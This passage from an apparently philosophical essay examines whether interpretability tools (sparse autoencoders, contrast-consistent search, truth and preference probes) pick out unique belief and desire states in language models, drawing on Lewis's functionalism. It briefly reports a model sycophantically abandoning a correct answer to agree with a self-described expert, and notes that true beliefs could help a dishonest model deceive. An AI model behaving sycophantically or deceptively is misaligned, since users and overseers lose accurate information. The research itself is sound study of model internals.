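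They also tested whether sparse autoencoders find *canonical* units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They compared eight dictionaries of between 768 and 98,304 latents, all for one layer of GPT-2. Adding certain latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one made the smaller one more accurate, so the smaller one was incomplete. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for "make sure" that had no close counterpart in the dictionary with 768.

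The larger dictionaries had the opposite fault, since many of their latents were compounds. The team trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 latents, on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 latents, and it accounted for 55% of the variation among those directions. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. It split one for the Android operating system into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The team concluded that no single dictionary size gives canonical units, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task.

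Sparse autoencoders of the same size also learn different latents when training is repeated. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used identical data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They matched the latents of two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Only 42% of latents were shared for a layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, and 30% for a layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. After nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the others, though many of the unmatched ones had clear meanings.

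*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose suggest that earlier results like this were due to smaller dictionaries and a different activation function. In their own tests, the overlap between runs with different seeds fell as the dictionary grew, and autoencoders with a sparsity penalty agreed more across seeds than those with a fixed number of active latents.

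In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing unstable latents did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when four times as many unstable latents were removed. The unstable latents from different runs also lay in much the same part of activation space, like different sets of axes for the same plane. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%. Autoencoders with a sparsity penalty had almost no unstable latents, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

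Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of data instead. Working with Google's Gemma 2, they compared autoencoders trained on less data with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the rebuilt activations were nearly as good, but only 2.2% of latents closely matched the reference. With 50 million, 28.9% did. They also prove that, with enough data, full and reduced training sets lead to the same features, but the proof assumes uniqueness, meaning that all the best solutions contain the same features.

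The language model stayed the same in all these experiments, so the differences came from the autoencoders. Requiring a state to be a latent in some sparse dictionary therefore doesn't pick out one set of states. Accepting only the latents that nearly every run finds would exclude many candidates, but a method can consistently give the wrong answer. In the umbrella network, for example, every run with three latents might find "rain without instruction" and miss the belief.

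### Short descriptions of the map

Another option is to allow any recoding but prefer the one with the shortest description. This excludes the look-up variable in a language model, because its table would need an entry for every possible text. Sutter and colleagues object that we have no principled way to weigh the simplicity of an alignment map against its accuracy. One answer is the principle of minimum description length, under which we add the length of the map to the length of a list of its errors and choose the map with the smallest total.

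As with grue, the total depends on the language of description. But translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed amount, the length of the translation program, so very large differences remain when the language changes. A table with billions of entries will have a higher total than a single direction in any reasonable language. The difference between d and d′ is only a few symbols, so a change of language may remove or reverse it.

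This standard also conflicts with the linear one. Naming a unit in a layer of 4,096 takes 12 bits, so we could specify a state like d′ in 24 bits plus a few more for "if and only if". A typical direction needs a weight for every unit, or 65,536 bits if each weight takes 16. If states with shorter descriptions are more natural, recoded pairs of units are far more natural than most of the directions researchers have found.

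A defender could reply that the network's weights already contain some directions. If unit 17 in the next layer reads the belief, "whatever unit 17 reads" is a very short description of it. This seems the right way to measure simplicity, because it describes states in terms of the network's own parts. But by this measure b and b2 are about equally simple, and a belief that no single unit reads would count as complex.

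### Prediction on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues also think a good mapping should use what the network supplies, but for a different reason. They want the mapping to predict what a system does with new inputs, such as arrows instead of faces in the puzzle with two pairs. For the prediction to hold, the state that carries the variable "the second pair matches" must take the right value when the inputs are new. They expect states native to how the system works to do this, but not foreign ones.

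One study located variables in language models using only linear maps. The locations of those variables helped predict how well the models would do on altered versions of a task. For example, a task might ask whether a price lies between two numbers, and the altered version might give the price in Turkish lira.

The argument needs an account of "native" that doesn't just mean "works on new inputs", or it explains nothing. Working on new inputs also doesn't exclude every artificial state, since a look-up table that covered every possible input would never fail on a new one. Such a table is useless to researchers because they would have to build it from a sample, and the sample doesn't determine the other entries. The jeweller has the same problem with grue. A map that follows b on every input tested so far and reverses it on all others fits the sample as well as b does. We have to prefer b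 before the new inputs arrive, so later tests can't be our reason for preferring it, although they can show that we were right.

Whether a map predicts well therefore depends partly on our interests. We choose the sample, the method of learning the map and the new inputs, though once these are fixed, whether the map still works is a matter of fact. Suppose that one researcher cares only about puzzles with faces, and another also cares about arrows. A state that tracks whether two faces match works perfectly for the first researcher but not for the second, so they could disagree about what the network represents even if they agree about everything it does. Geiger and colleagues accept this, and expect the right restrictions on maps to vary with the kind of system and task.

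This standard differs from Lewis's naturalness, which was supposed to hold independently of anyone's aims. It is closer to what Weatherson calls epistemic naturalness, which belongs to properties that are safe to generalise from. It also leaves several realizers in the umbrella networks. If a new input affects the output only through b and d, the pair b and d′ predicts the umbrella just as well, because we can calculate either pair from the other. b2 copies b, so the two always give the same predictions.

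### What training selects

We might be able to use a network's training history to identify its natural states without reference to our own aims. By this standard, a state is natural if training shaped it because of what it contributed to the network's performance.

This gives a definite reason to reject the look-up variable, which depends on m, a hidden unit that gives each input a number but has no connection to the output. The usual training method changes each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. Changing the weights that lead into m would not affect the error, so training leaves them as they were, and m carries information about the inputs only by accident.

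Some evidence suggests that training has a recognisable effect on a network's internal states. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. Automatically generated explanations of the random copy's latents could still score highly, so a plausible label alone would not have revealed the difference. Sutter and colleagues' linear maps scored higher as Pythia learned its task, which also suggests that training has an effect.

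Selection also helps explain how a network could be wrong, even though an algorithm with the error built in always fits the network better. Geiger and colleagues suggest that if a larger system treats an answer as an error and tends to correct it, we have a reason to prefer the simpler algorithm without the error and say that the network made a mistake. Training can be such a system.

The standard is a problem for functionalists, who define belief by causes and effects. Suppose someone assigned weights at random and happened to reproduce a trained network exactly. The two networks would have the same internal causes and effects, but only the trained one would have natural states, and so only it would have beliefs.

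Another difficulty is that training adjusts weights regardless of how we describe the resulting states. In a trained version of the umbrella network, the weights that make d useful also make d′ useful, because d and d′ describe the same pair of units. Selection by training therefore excludes states that depend on idle parts of a network, but not recodings of the working parts. It also doesn't distinguish b from b2, since the output depends on b only through b2, and training would have had to shape both.

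## Candidates for belief and desire in language models

Researchers have proposed that particular directions in language models' activations are the models' beliefs or preferences. Each proposal comes with conditions that a state has to meet, so we can count the states that meet them, as we did for the umbrella network.

### A role that any labelling fills

An early proposal for identifying belief relied almost entirely on logic. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for finding what a model takes to be true without using its answers or any human labels. Burns and colleagues reasoned that few other features of a model would share truth's logical structure, in which exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

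Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, turns each yes/no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A linear probe converts the model's activations for each text into a probability that the text is true. Call these probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average, over all questions, of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

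The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for every text, so the second term is zero only when one of the two probabilities is 0. To keep the probe from just distinguishing "Yes" from "No", the team first subtracted the average activations for texts with the same ending from each text's activations.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, and the models' own answers 67.2%. Probes trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. In one model, putting a list of absurd answers before each question cut the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly. The probe seemed to have found information in the model that its answers did not reflect.

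However, the two conditions do not constrain which answer the probe gives. If we answer ten unconnected questions by tossing a coin, setting p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for "yes" and the reverse for "no", both terms are zero for every question. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, and at most one of them matches the model's beliefs.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved the general result in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Their first theorem is that for any yes/no feature of the questions, there is a probe that outputs that feature and scores perfectly. Their second theorem is that an imperfect probe can be changed to give any other labelling by replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever its answers differ from that labelling. The new probe has exactly the same score, provided that the second term treats high and low probabilities alike.

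The theorems concern the probabilities that meet the conditions, but a linear probe may be unable to produce all of them. This limit hardly matters with ten questions and thousands of dimensions, because a linear probe can divide so few points in almost any way. With thousands of questions, the probe can produce only divisions that the activations already support, and which of these it learns depends on what is prominent in the activations.

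### What logic can exclude

The conditions also leave "true" and "false" interchangeable. Reversing every answer changes nothing, just as a NOT gate still computes NOT when we swap its labels. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways round and kept the better result, which requires knowing the correct answers. They suggested using conjunctions to avoid this. There are eight ways to label p, q and "p and q" as true or false, but only four of them respect the meaning of "and":

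| p | q | p and q | All three reversed | Is the reversal consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | F, F, F | Yes |
| T | F | F | F, T, T | No |
| F | T | F | T, F, T | No |
| F | F | F | T, T, T | Yes |

A conjunction can reveal which end of the probe is "true" only if p and q have different truth values, which is the case Burns and colleagues describe.

Adding more compound sentences doesn't reduce the number of consistent labellings below four. Each labelling is a row of the truth table for p and q, and every row gives consistent values to "p or q", "if p then q" and every other compound. Likewise, ten unconnected statements have 1,024 consistent labellings, however many compounds we add. Each labelling describes a way the world could be, and logical consistency alone doesn't determine which one is true.

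Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in practice. In one experiment, probes on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, were meant to detect whether film reviews were positive. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and a substantial number of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by their last word. In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes tracked her opinion and not the review, although they may only have detected whether her word matched the proposed answer.

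In another test, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts correctly except when they were about companies, which she got wrong on purpose because she disliked capitalism. The probes then classified new texts on which she had given no opinion. Almost half of the probes predicted the wrong answers she would give about companies, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

Alice's opinion is a more serious rival to the model's own beliefs than the bananas are. A model that predicts text by many different people needs states that track what those people believe, and these states should satisfy consistency conditions about as well as the model's own beliefs do. Farquhar and colleagues therefore do not expect more consistency conditions to solve the problem. Burns had suggested elsewhere that a model might have few enough truth-like features for researchers to list them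 and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model could usefully represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts in a pair, which is the ending. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the original method tacitly assumes the next most prominent difference is knowledge. Researchers could remove other differences too, but they would have to decide which ones are distractions. The more recent experiments on truth described below avoid this problem by training probes on statements that the researchers already know to be true or false.

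### Four requirements on a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that neither logic nor correct answers alone can identify a belief. They propose four requirements that a representation can meet to varying degrees.

*Accuracy* means that the representation is mostly right about things the model should know. If we know the answers to seven of the ten questions and require the representation to match all seven, only 2³ = 8 of the 1,024 labellings remain. But we may have wanted the probe for the other three questions. A fair test can include only settled, unambiguous claims, and on those claims truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann examined probes that other researchers had trained for accuracy alone. The probes scored over 80% on common facts, but only 40%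 to 60% once the test included negated statements such as "Penguins cannot fly".

Herrmann and Levinstein grant that requiring beliefs to be reasonable, as Lewis's principles of humanity do, may be more appealing philosophically. But they prefer accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs better explain a model's success.

*Coherence* means that the representation obeys logic, extends to compound sentences, and classifies paraphrases the same way. This excludes the probes that failed on negations, but not "true in world w", for any possible world w, or "believed by most Westerners".

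*Uniformity* means that we can read the representation in the same way whatever the subject. A direction that indicates truth for statements about cities but falsehood for statements about numbers would not be uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement, since a representation that looks inconsistent across subjects today might count as uniform once researchers have better tools. The requirement therefore depends partly on the investigators, as does the standard of prediction on new inputs.

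*Use* means that the model relies on the representation as it would rely on a belief. In their example, the prompt describes a rainy day on which you don't want to get wet and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. An experimenter pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief.

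Here is how some rival candidates fare:

| Candidate | Requirement that excludes it |
|---|---|
| Whether the prompt ends in "Banana" or "Shed" | Accuracy |
| The reverse of the truth | Accuracy |
| Truth for cities, falsehood for numbers | Uniformity |
| A record of the truth that never affects the output | Use |
| What most scientists accept | Possibly none |
| A copy of the belief in the next layer | None |

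Scientific acceptance and truth differ mainly on questions that are too disputed to include in a test of accuracy. We might be able to distinguish them by use, if we could find cases where the model's behaviour depends on one and not the other. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that it is hard to say how a model should use a belief without knowing its goals. True beliefs help an honest model inform people and a dishonest one deceive them, so the same belief can lead to opposite outputs. So we need to know something about the model's desires to test a candidate for belief.

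### Whether truth probes agree

Several experiments from 2026 show how far probes meet these requirements. They mostly score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fiction, and ethical claims. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But these probes scored about 0.55, little better than guessing, when the model abandoned its earlier answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A single probe trained on all the data worked well in every case, so the model had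 a general truth direction that the probes trained on one kind of statement had not found.

The team found more than one such direction by training a probe on all the data, removing its direction from the activations, training another probe on what was left, and repeating the process. The first five directions were at right angles to one another, and each accurately distinguished true from false across all the kinds of data. After removing the directions that several kinds of data shared, the team found others that worked for only one kind.

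Finding five directions at right angles to each other does not show that the model has five belief states. Two units that both copy the rain input also have directions at right angles, but the units could be parts of one state. To tell whether the directions are separate realizers, we have to find out what each one does.

Ying and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model with 1,024 factual questions. They pushed the activations along each direction and measured how far the model favoured the right answer over a wrong one of the same type. Directions specific to one kind of data increased the odds of the right answer by about 5% on average, while the general direction reduced them by about 7%. These effects are small, but they suggest that the direction that best met the uniformity requirement failed the test of use, and that most of those that passed were not uniform. The team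 suggests that the general direction may be a blend of the specific ones, which would make it useful for reading the model but not part of how the model works. They also note that the questions tested only factual knowledge, whereas the general direction also carried information about sycophancy.

A failure to steer is also limited evidence because the direction for reading a state can differ from the one for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions for detecting and changing truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The best direction for detecting a concept was never the best for changing it. Steering worked better along directions closer to the *mean difference*, the line from the average activation for one class of texts to the average for the other. This separation appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model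 and concept. The general truth direction might therefore belong to a state that the model does use, even though pushing along that direction does not help.

Truth directions also vary between layers of the same model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly studies another Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. Probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes from layers 4 to 10 got almost every one wrong. That would happen if the early direction registered only whether the city and the country belong together. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence, so an experimenter who looked only at early layers could easily mistake a different feature for belief.

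The truth direction also depended on the prompt. When the question "Is the following correct?" came before the statement, the truth direction for simple facts was almost at right angles to the one found without the question. But the angle may exaggerate the change. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary angles between probes explained only 56% of the variation in how well one probe worked on another's data. Angles that gave more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot explained 98%. Two probes can point in very different directions and still classify statements the same way if they differ mainly in directions where the activations hardly vary.

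Testing a probe on new data is therefore more informative than comparing angles. In such tests, Poulis and colleagues found that adding the question sharply reduced the accuracy of the original probes in some layers. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The model's activations thus contained the information, but along a different direction from the one that worked for shorter lists. The team used models with at most 9 billion parameters and did not examine the models' outputs.

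Poulis and colleagues also describe related work from 2025. One study found that probes carried over well to simple logical variations of a statement but less well to general-knowledge tests. Another found that corrupting the wording of the statements made probes less reliable. A third found that a probe's output for a statement can change when a premise comes before it. Only the first two findings count against a candidate for belief, because a premise can be evidence and a belief ought to change with the evidence.

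### Preferences read from choices

Researchers looking for desires have usually started from a model's choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which one they would prefer. They put each pair in both orders and fitted a *utility*, a number for how much the model values an outcome. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome x varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x), so that

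probability of choosing x over y = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Adding 10 to every mean, or doubling every mean and every σ, leaves all these probabilities unchanged. This kind of non-uniqueness is as harmless as a choice of units.

The larger the model, the better such utilities fitted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of options formed a cycle, in which the model preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x. When these models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

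The team then trained linear probes to predict each outcome's utility from the model's activations on a description of that outcome. As models got larger, the probes came to predict choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to those choices. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that utilities exist inside the models. But a probe can predict choices from facts about an outcome, such as whether it involves money or death, even if the model has no separate state for how good the outcome is. Even if the probe does read such a state, its accuracy does not show that the state causes the choice.

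Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) designed the experiments in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* around these gaps. They had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 choose which of two tasks to do, and used a pool of 6,000 tasks to fit utilities and to train and test a linear probe. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.87 with Gemma's utilities and 0.94 with Qwen's. The probe did nearly as well on topics missing from its training data, and better than a probe trained on a separate program's encoding of the task text alone.

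To separate value from subject matter, the researchers kept the tasks fixed and changed the model's preferences. Normally the main probe scored harmful tasks much lower than harmless ones on the same topics, by an average of 4.52 in Gemma. When a prompt told the model to play an evil character, the probe scored the harmful tasks higher instead, by an average of 1.15. The text-only probe's scores shifted in the same direction, but it still scored harmful tasks lower. Instructions such as "you adore cheese" also changed the main probe's scores for the relevant tasks, closely matching the changes in the model's choices.

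They tested whether the probe's direction affects choices by adding it to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. In Gemma, the chance of choosing the first task then ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on the strength and sign of the change, while a random direction had no effect. In Qwen, the methods they tried produced no comparable effect, even though the probe had predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's. So the direction in Gemma has both the causes and the effects we would expect of a preference, while the direction in Qwen has only the causes, as far as these tests can show.

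Gilg and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the direction is unique. They report that several probes at right angles to one another track preferences on tasks like those in the training data. The direction also depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. When they left out one of the five sources of tasks and retrained the probe, the cosine similarity between the new and old directions ranged from 0.71 to 0.96. They also cite Khan and colleagues (2025), who warn that question format substantially affects what such studies measure.

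It is also unclear whose preferences these are. The probe trained on Gemma's default character also predicted the evil character's choices, with a correlation of 0.24, although the two characters' utilities were slightly opposed. Gilg and colleagues infer that characters share some of the mechanisms for preference, and found no sign that a single set of preferences underlies them all. If they are right, it may be better to apply the role definition to a model playing a particular character than to the model as a whole. The search for beliefs similarly has to separate the model's view from Alice's.

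### Finding a belief and a desire together

The Ramsey–Lewis definition identifies belief and desire as a pair, but these studies look for one while making assumptions about the other. Tests of whether a model uses a truth direction usually assume that it is trying to answer correctly. Tests of a preference direction assume that the model understands what the two tasks involve.

An experiment by Mazeika and colleagues comes closest to a joint test. They compared a model's utility for "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" with the average of its utilities for wins by individual candidates, weighted by how likely each win was. The two values were closer in larger models, although the prompt gave no probabilities. If a model weighs outcomes in this way, we can infer its beliefs from its utilities. Suppose there are only two possible candidates, whose wins have utilities of 8 and 2, and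 the model gives the party's victory a utility of 6.5. Then, assuming that the party wins, the model must give the first candidate a probability of (6.5 − 2) / (8 − 2) = 0.75.

Ramsey pioneered this way of inferring beliefs and desires from preferences in 1926. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that it would work for language models, because it was unclear whether the models had preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that the models' choices were fairly consistent, which weakens that doubt. However, the calculation assumes that the model maximises expected utility, and a single equation no longer determines the probabilities when there are three candidates. The calculation also describes the model's choices without locating a belief or a desire in the activations.

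A test of the full role would alter both the belief and the desire in one model. In the rain example, an experimenter could weaken the belief that umbrellas keep people dry, and separately reverse the preference for staying dry. Weakening the belief should make the model less likely to recommend the umbrella if it favours staying dry, and more likely if it favours getting wet. None of the studies described here makes both changes.

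Such a test would also need to check that the two states have different causes, as F1 and F2 require, because there is some evidence that a single direction may play both roles. Gilg and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues (2025) found a single axis in a Qwen model that controlled its choices in tasks about value, sentiment and truth. Gilg and colleagues' own preference probe also scored true statements higher than false ones in both models. The simplest explanation may be that the models prefer to say true things. An instruction to lie should reverse that preference without changing the belief, but a reversal in the probe's scores would not be conclusive, because the text-only probe's scores also reversed when the prompt included "you must lie".

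If evidence moved only one state and instructions moved only the other, the two states could not share an axis. More than one pair of states could still fit the role definitions, however. In Gemma, pushing along the preference direction had most of its effect between layers 17 and 26. If the direction also tracks preferences in several of those layers, each of them contains a state with the right causes and effects, like b and b2 in the deeper umbrella network.

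## Whether a unique realizer is needed

If several pairs of states in a network fill the roles of belief and desire, Lewis's first rule implies that the network has no beliefs or desires, however well each pair fits. That rule is strict, and Lewis later relaxed it. There are several other ways to handle ties, and they lead to different conclusions about what a network wants.

### How Lewis's view of ties changed

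Lewis's requirement of a unique realization was conditional from the start. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* begins with Carnap's proposal that when a theory has several realizations, its terms name the members of one of them, though nothing settles which. Lewis thought this conceded too much to people who regard theories as mere calculating devices, and preferred to say that the terms name nothing. But he would insist on a unique realization only "unless it is a standard too high to be met", and he granted that if ties between realizations were inevitable, we could not reasonably treat theories that have them as failures. He was strict because he knew of no good reason why scientists shouldn't hope for uniqueness. Trained networks may provide such a reason, since Méloux and colleagues found small networks in which a single algorithm fits in several different places.

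In 1972, Lewis applied the rule to the detective's story about X, Y and Z. Suppose the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and equally true of Green, Peacock and Scarlet. Lewis thought we would be "most inclined" to call the story false and to say that none of the three letters names anybody. This seems wrong about Y. Peacock set the bomb in both versions, so the police could reasonably arrest Peacock.

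They could do so on his later view, which makes a subject's attitudes indeterminate only where the tied schemes of interpretation conflict. Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers, Volume I*, gives two rules for describing such a subject. The cautious rule ascribes only the attitudes on which all the tied schemes agree, and the daring rule ascribes every attitude that any of them assigns.

By 1994, Lewis was inclined to say that the name of a doubly occupied role is "sometimes or always" ambiguous. This also rescues his argument for identifying mental states with physical ones, which failed when two states occupied the role. "The desire" names the first occupant on one reading and the second on the other, so the two occupants need not be identical.

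### When a tie makes a difference

In the umbrella network, b copies the rain input, d copies the instruction to keep dry, and the recoded desire d′ is on when b and d have the same value. If clause F2 requires only that the instruction makes a difference to the desire, then both (b, d) and (b, d′) realize the theory.

If we keep b as the belief and allow only reversible recodings, d and d′ are the only candidates for the desire. In rain, the umbrella output is on exactly when the desire is on, so the desire must match d. In dry weather, the desire must distinguish the two remaining cases, so it either matches d, which gives d itself, or is on exactly when d is off, which gives d′.

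| Situation | Umbrella taken | d | d′ | Wants to stay dry (cautious rule) | Wants to stay dry (daring rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and instruction | Yes | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Rain only | No | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Instruction only | No | 1 | 0 | Indeterminate | Yes |
| Neither | No | 0 | 1 | Indeterminate | Yes |

The belief is in the same position as Peacock because b belongs to both pairs. The desire is also the same under both pairs whenever it rains, but it differs in both dry cases.

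The choice of pair makes no difference to what the network does on a dry day, but it can still mislead someone. Suppose an inspector examines the network on a dry day after it has received the instruction. If she reads d, she reports that the network wants to stay dry, and if she reads d′, she reports that it doesn't. If she also makes the usual assumption that news about the weather won't change whether someone minds getting wet, the second report will lead her to wrongly expect no umbrella when the rain starts.

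Changing only the belief also requires a different intervention under each pair. If she switches b on and holds d fixed, the umbrella opens. If she instead holds d′ fixed at 0 while switching b on, she also has to switch d off, and the umbrella stays closed.

The tie between b and b2, its copy in the deeper network, is much less serious. Both are on for the same inputs, so "the network believes that it is raining" has the same truth value whichever one we count as the belief. They differ only if someone switches b2 off while b stays on, and commonsense psychology doesn't settle what the network believes in that case. One d′ makes a network's attitudes more indeterminate than a thousand copies of b would. Whether the realizers are on in the same circumstances is therefore a better guide to indeterminacy than how many there are.

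### Counting what every realizer agrees on

The cautious rule seems the most reasonable response to a tie, but it lets us say very little about whether the umbrella network wants to stay dry. The network determinately wants to when it is raining and it takes the umbrella, and determinately doesn't when it is raining and it leaves the umbrella behind. An observer who knew only the weather and what the network did could draw the same conclusions, and functionalists hoped to learn more than that by looking inside the network.

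The rule also has an odd logical consequence. On a dry day, "the network wants to stay dry or it doesn't" is true on both realizers, but neither half is true on both.

The daring rule always gives an answer, but not a good one. It implies that the network wants to stay dry on a dry day when nobody has told it to, and that this desire disappears when the rain starts. If the tied schemes assign opposite desires, the daring rule ascribes both. For example, Ann, who gave the courier money for medicine, would want him both to deliver it and to steal it.

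In some cases the cautious rule leaves nothing determinate about any individual. In *Of Mice and Madmen*, Elliott imagines six mice with five neurons each. There are two kinds of neuron, and the kind in the majority determines which of two ways a mouse behaves. Three mice behave each way. According to the theory of mouse psychology, there are two mental states, each of which *typically* causes one kind of behaviour, where "typically" allows one exception.

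The obvious grouping puts the three mice that behave in the first way in one mental state and the rest in the other. Swapping any mouse in the first group with any mouse in the second gives another acceptable grouping, because the theory allows the one exception this creates in each group. Every mouse can therefore be placed in either group, so it is indeterminate which state any of them is in.

Elliott argues that Lewis's theory has this problem when applied to people, because it defines roles by what is typical of a very large population, where one more exception makes no difference. A similar argument applies to the runs of a single language model. Suppose a state counts as the belief that Paris is in France if it has the right causes and effects on nearly all of a million prompts. Then we can reclassify any single prompt as one where the model lacks the belief, and the fit will still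 be good enough. It would be determinate that the model has the belief on most prompts, but there would be no particular prompt on which it determinately has the belief.

One solution is to prefer the grouping with the fewest exceptions. Elliott objects that this rules out cases Lewis wanted to allow, such as a paralysed man whose pain has none of the usual effects. In a network, it would leave less room for beliefs that don't play their usual role. Elliott also suggests preferring more natural states, which would be a new use of naturalness in Lewis's theory. He warns that this would first require an objective account of which states are more natural, and he doesn't sound hopeful about getting one.

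He does not think all indeterminacy is a defect. A functionalist can accept severely indeterminate mental states in a few people, or in most members of a strange non-human species, but not in most actual humans. A neural network could easily be one of the strange cases, so ties in networks need not refute functionalism about people, though this does little to help someone find out what a particular network wants.

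### Having some realizer or other

Role functionalists seem able to ignore ties, because a system with two states that play the desire role is still in *some* such state, just like a system with one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main attraction of this view is that creatures with different insides can literally share a mental state. The usual objection, from the skillet example, is that the underlying state does all the causing. Lewis later compared a role property to the property of having been fried in one suburb or boiled in another, which is not what cooks a piece of meat.

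Even if role properties can be causes, they don't remove the tie between d and d′. "Some state that plays the desire role is on" is true whenever either is on, so the role functionalist gets the same answers as the daring rule, including the unprompted desire to stay dry on a dry day. The view was meant to handle differences between creatures, and it still needs a single occupant within each creature. Lewis's own version of the role property explicitly requires one, since it is the property of being in *the* state that occupies the role for one's kind.

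For b and b2, a different idea of Lewis's works better. He describes two calculators of the same design that store a carried digit in one of two registers, depending on the position of a switch. He recommends saying that the same state plays the carrying role in both machines, namely the state of whichever register the switch selects, rather than that different states play it. Similarly, we could call the belief "the rain signal on its way to the output" and treat b and b2 as stages of it. Strictly, this adds a third candidate, but it is harmless because all three agree for every input. No such description can cover both d and d′, because they give opposite answers whenever the weather is dry.

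### Choosing a realizer arbitrarily

Carnap eventually defined theoretical terms with an operator from the mathematician David Hilbert. The expression εx F(x) names something that is F, if anything is, but does not determine which. With this operator, "the belief" and "the desire" would name the members of some pair that realizes the theory. The operator has to select the pair as a whole, because if the theory were only F3, which b and d satisfy in either order, separate selections could make b both the belief and the desire.

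Arbitrary choice avoids the odd logic of the cautious rule, because on a dry day the network either wants to stay dry or it doesn't. But no fact about the network makes one answer correct, and nobody could find out which it is. We also can't assert any more than before, just as someone who says "let n be a prime between 10 and 20" can conclude only what is true of all of 11, 13, 17 and 19.

Mathematicians can choose arbitrarily which square root of −1 to call i, but exchanging d and d′ would change the inspector's report. She could stipulate that by "desire" she means d, but she would probably have a reason, such as that d follows the instruction in any weather. If the reason is good, it belongs in the definition, and the choice is no longer arbitrary.

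### Different explanations for different purposes

A pluralist would say we don't have to choose. Méloux and colleagues note that scientific explanations are often compatible because they answer different questions or leave out different details. But they kept the question and the method fixed in their own search, in order to find explanations that do conflict. They count two explanations as incompatible if the two involve different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

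That standard is stricter than an account of belief requires. It treats b and b2 as competing candidates, although using either one attributes the same beliefs to the network for every input. Pluralism seems right here, because b is the better state for finding out when the network first registered the rain, and b2 is the better one to change if we want to close the umbrella with the least disturbance.

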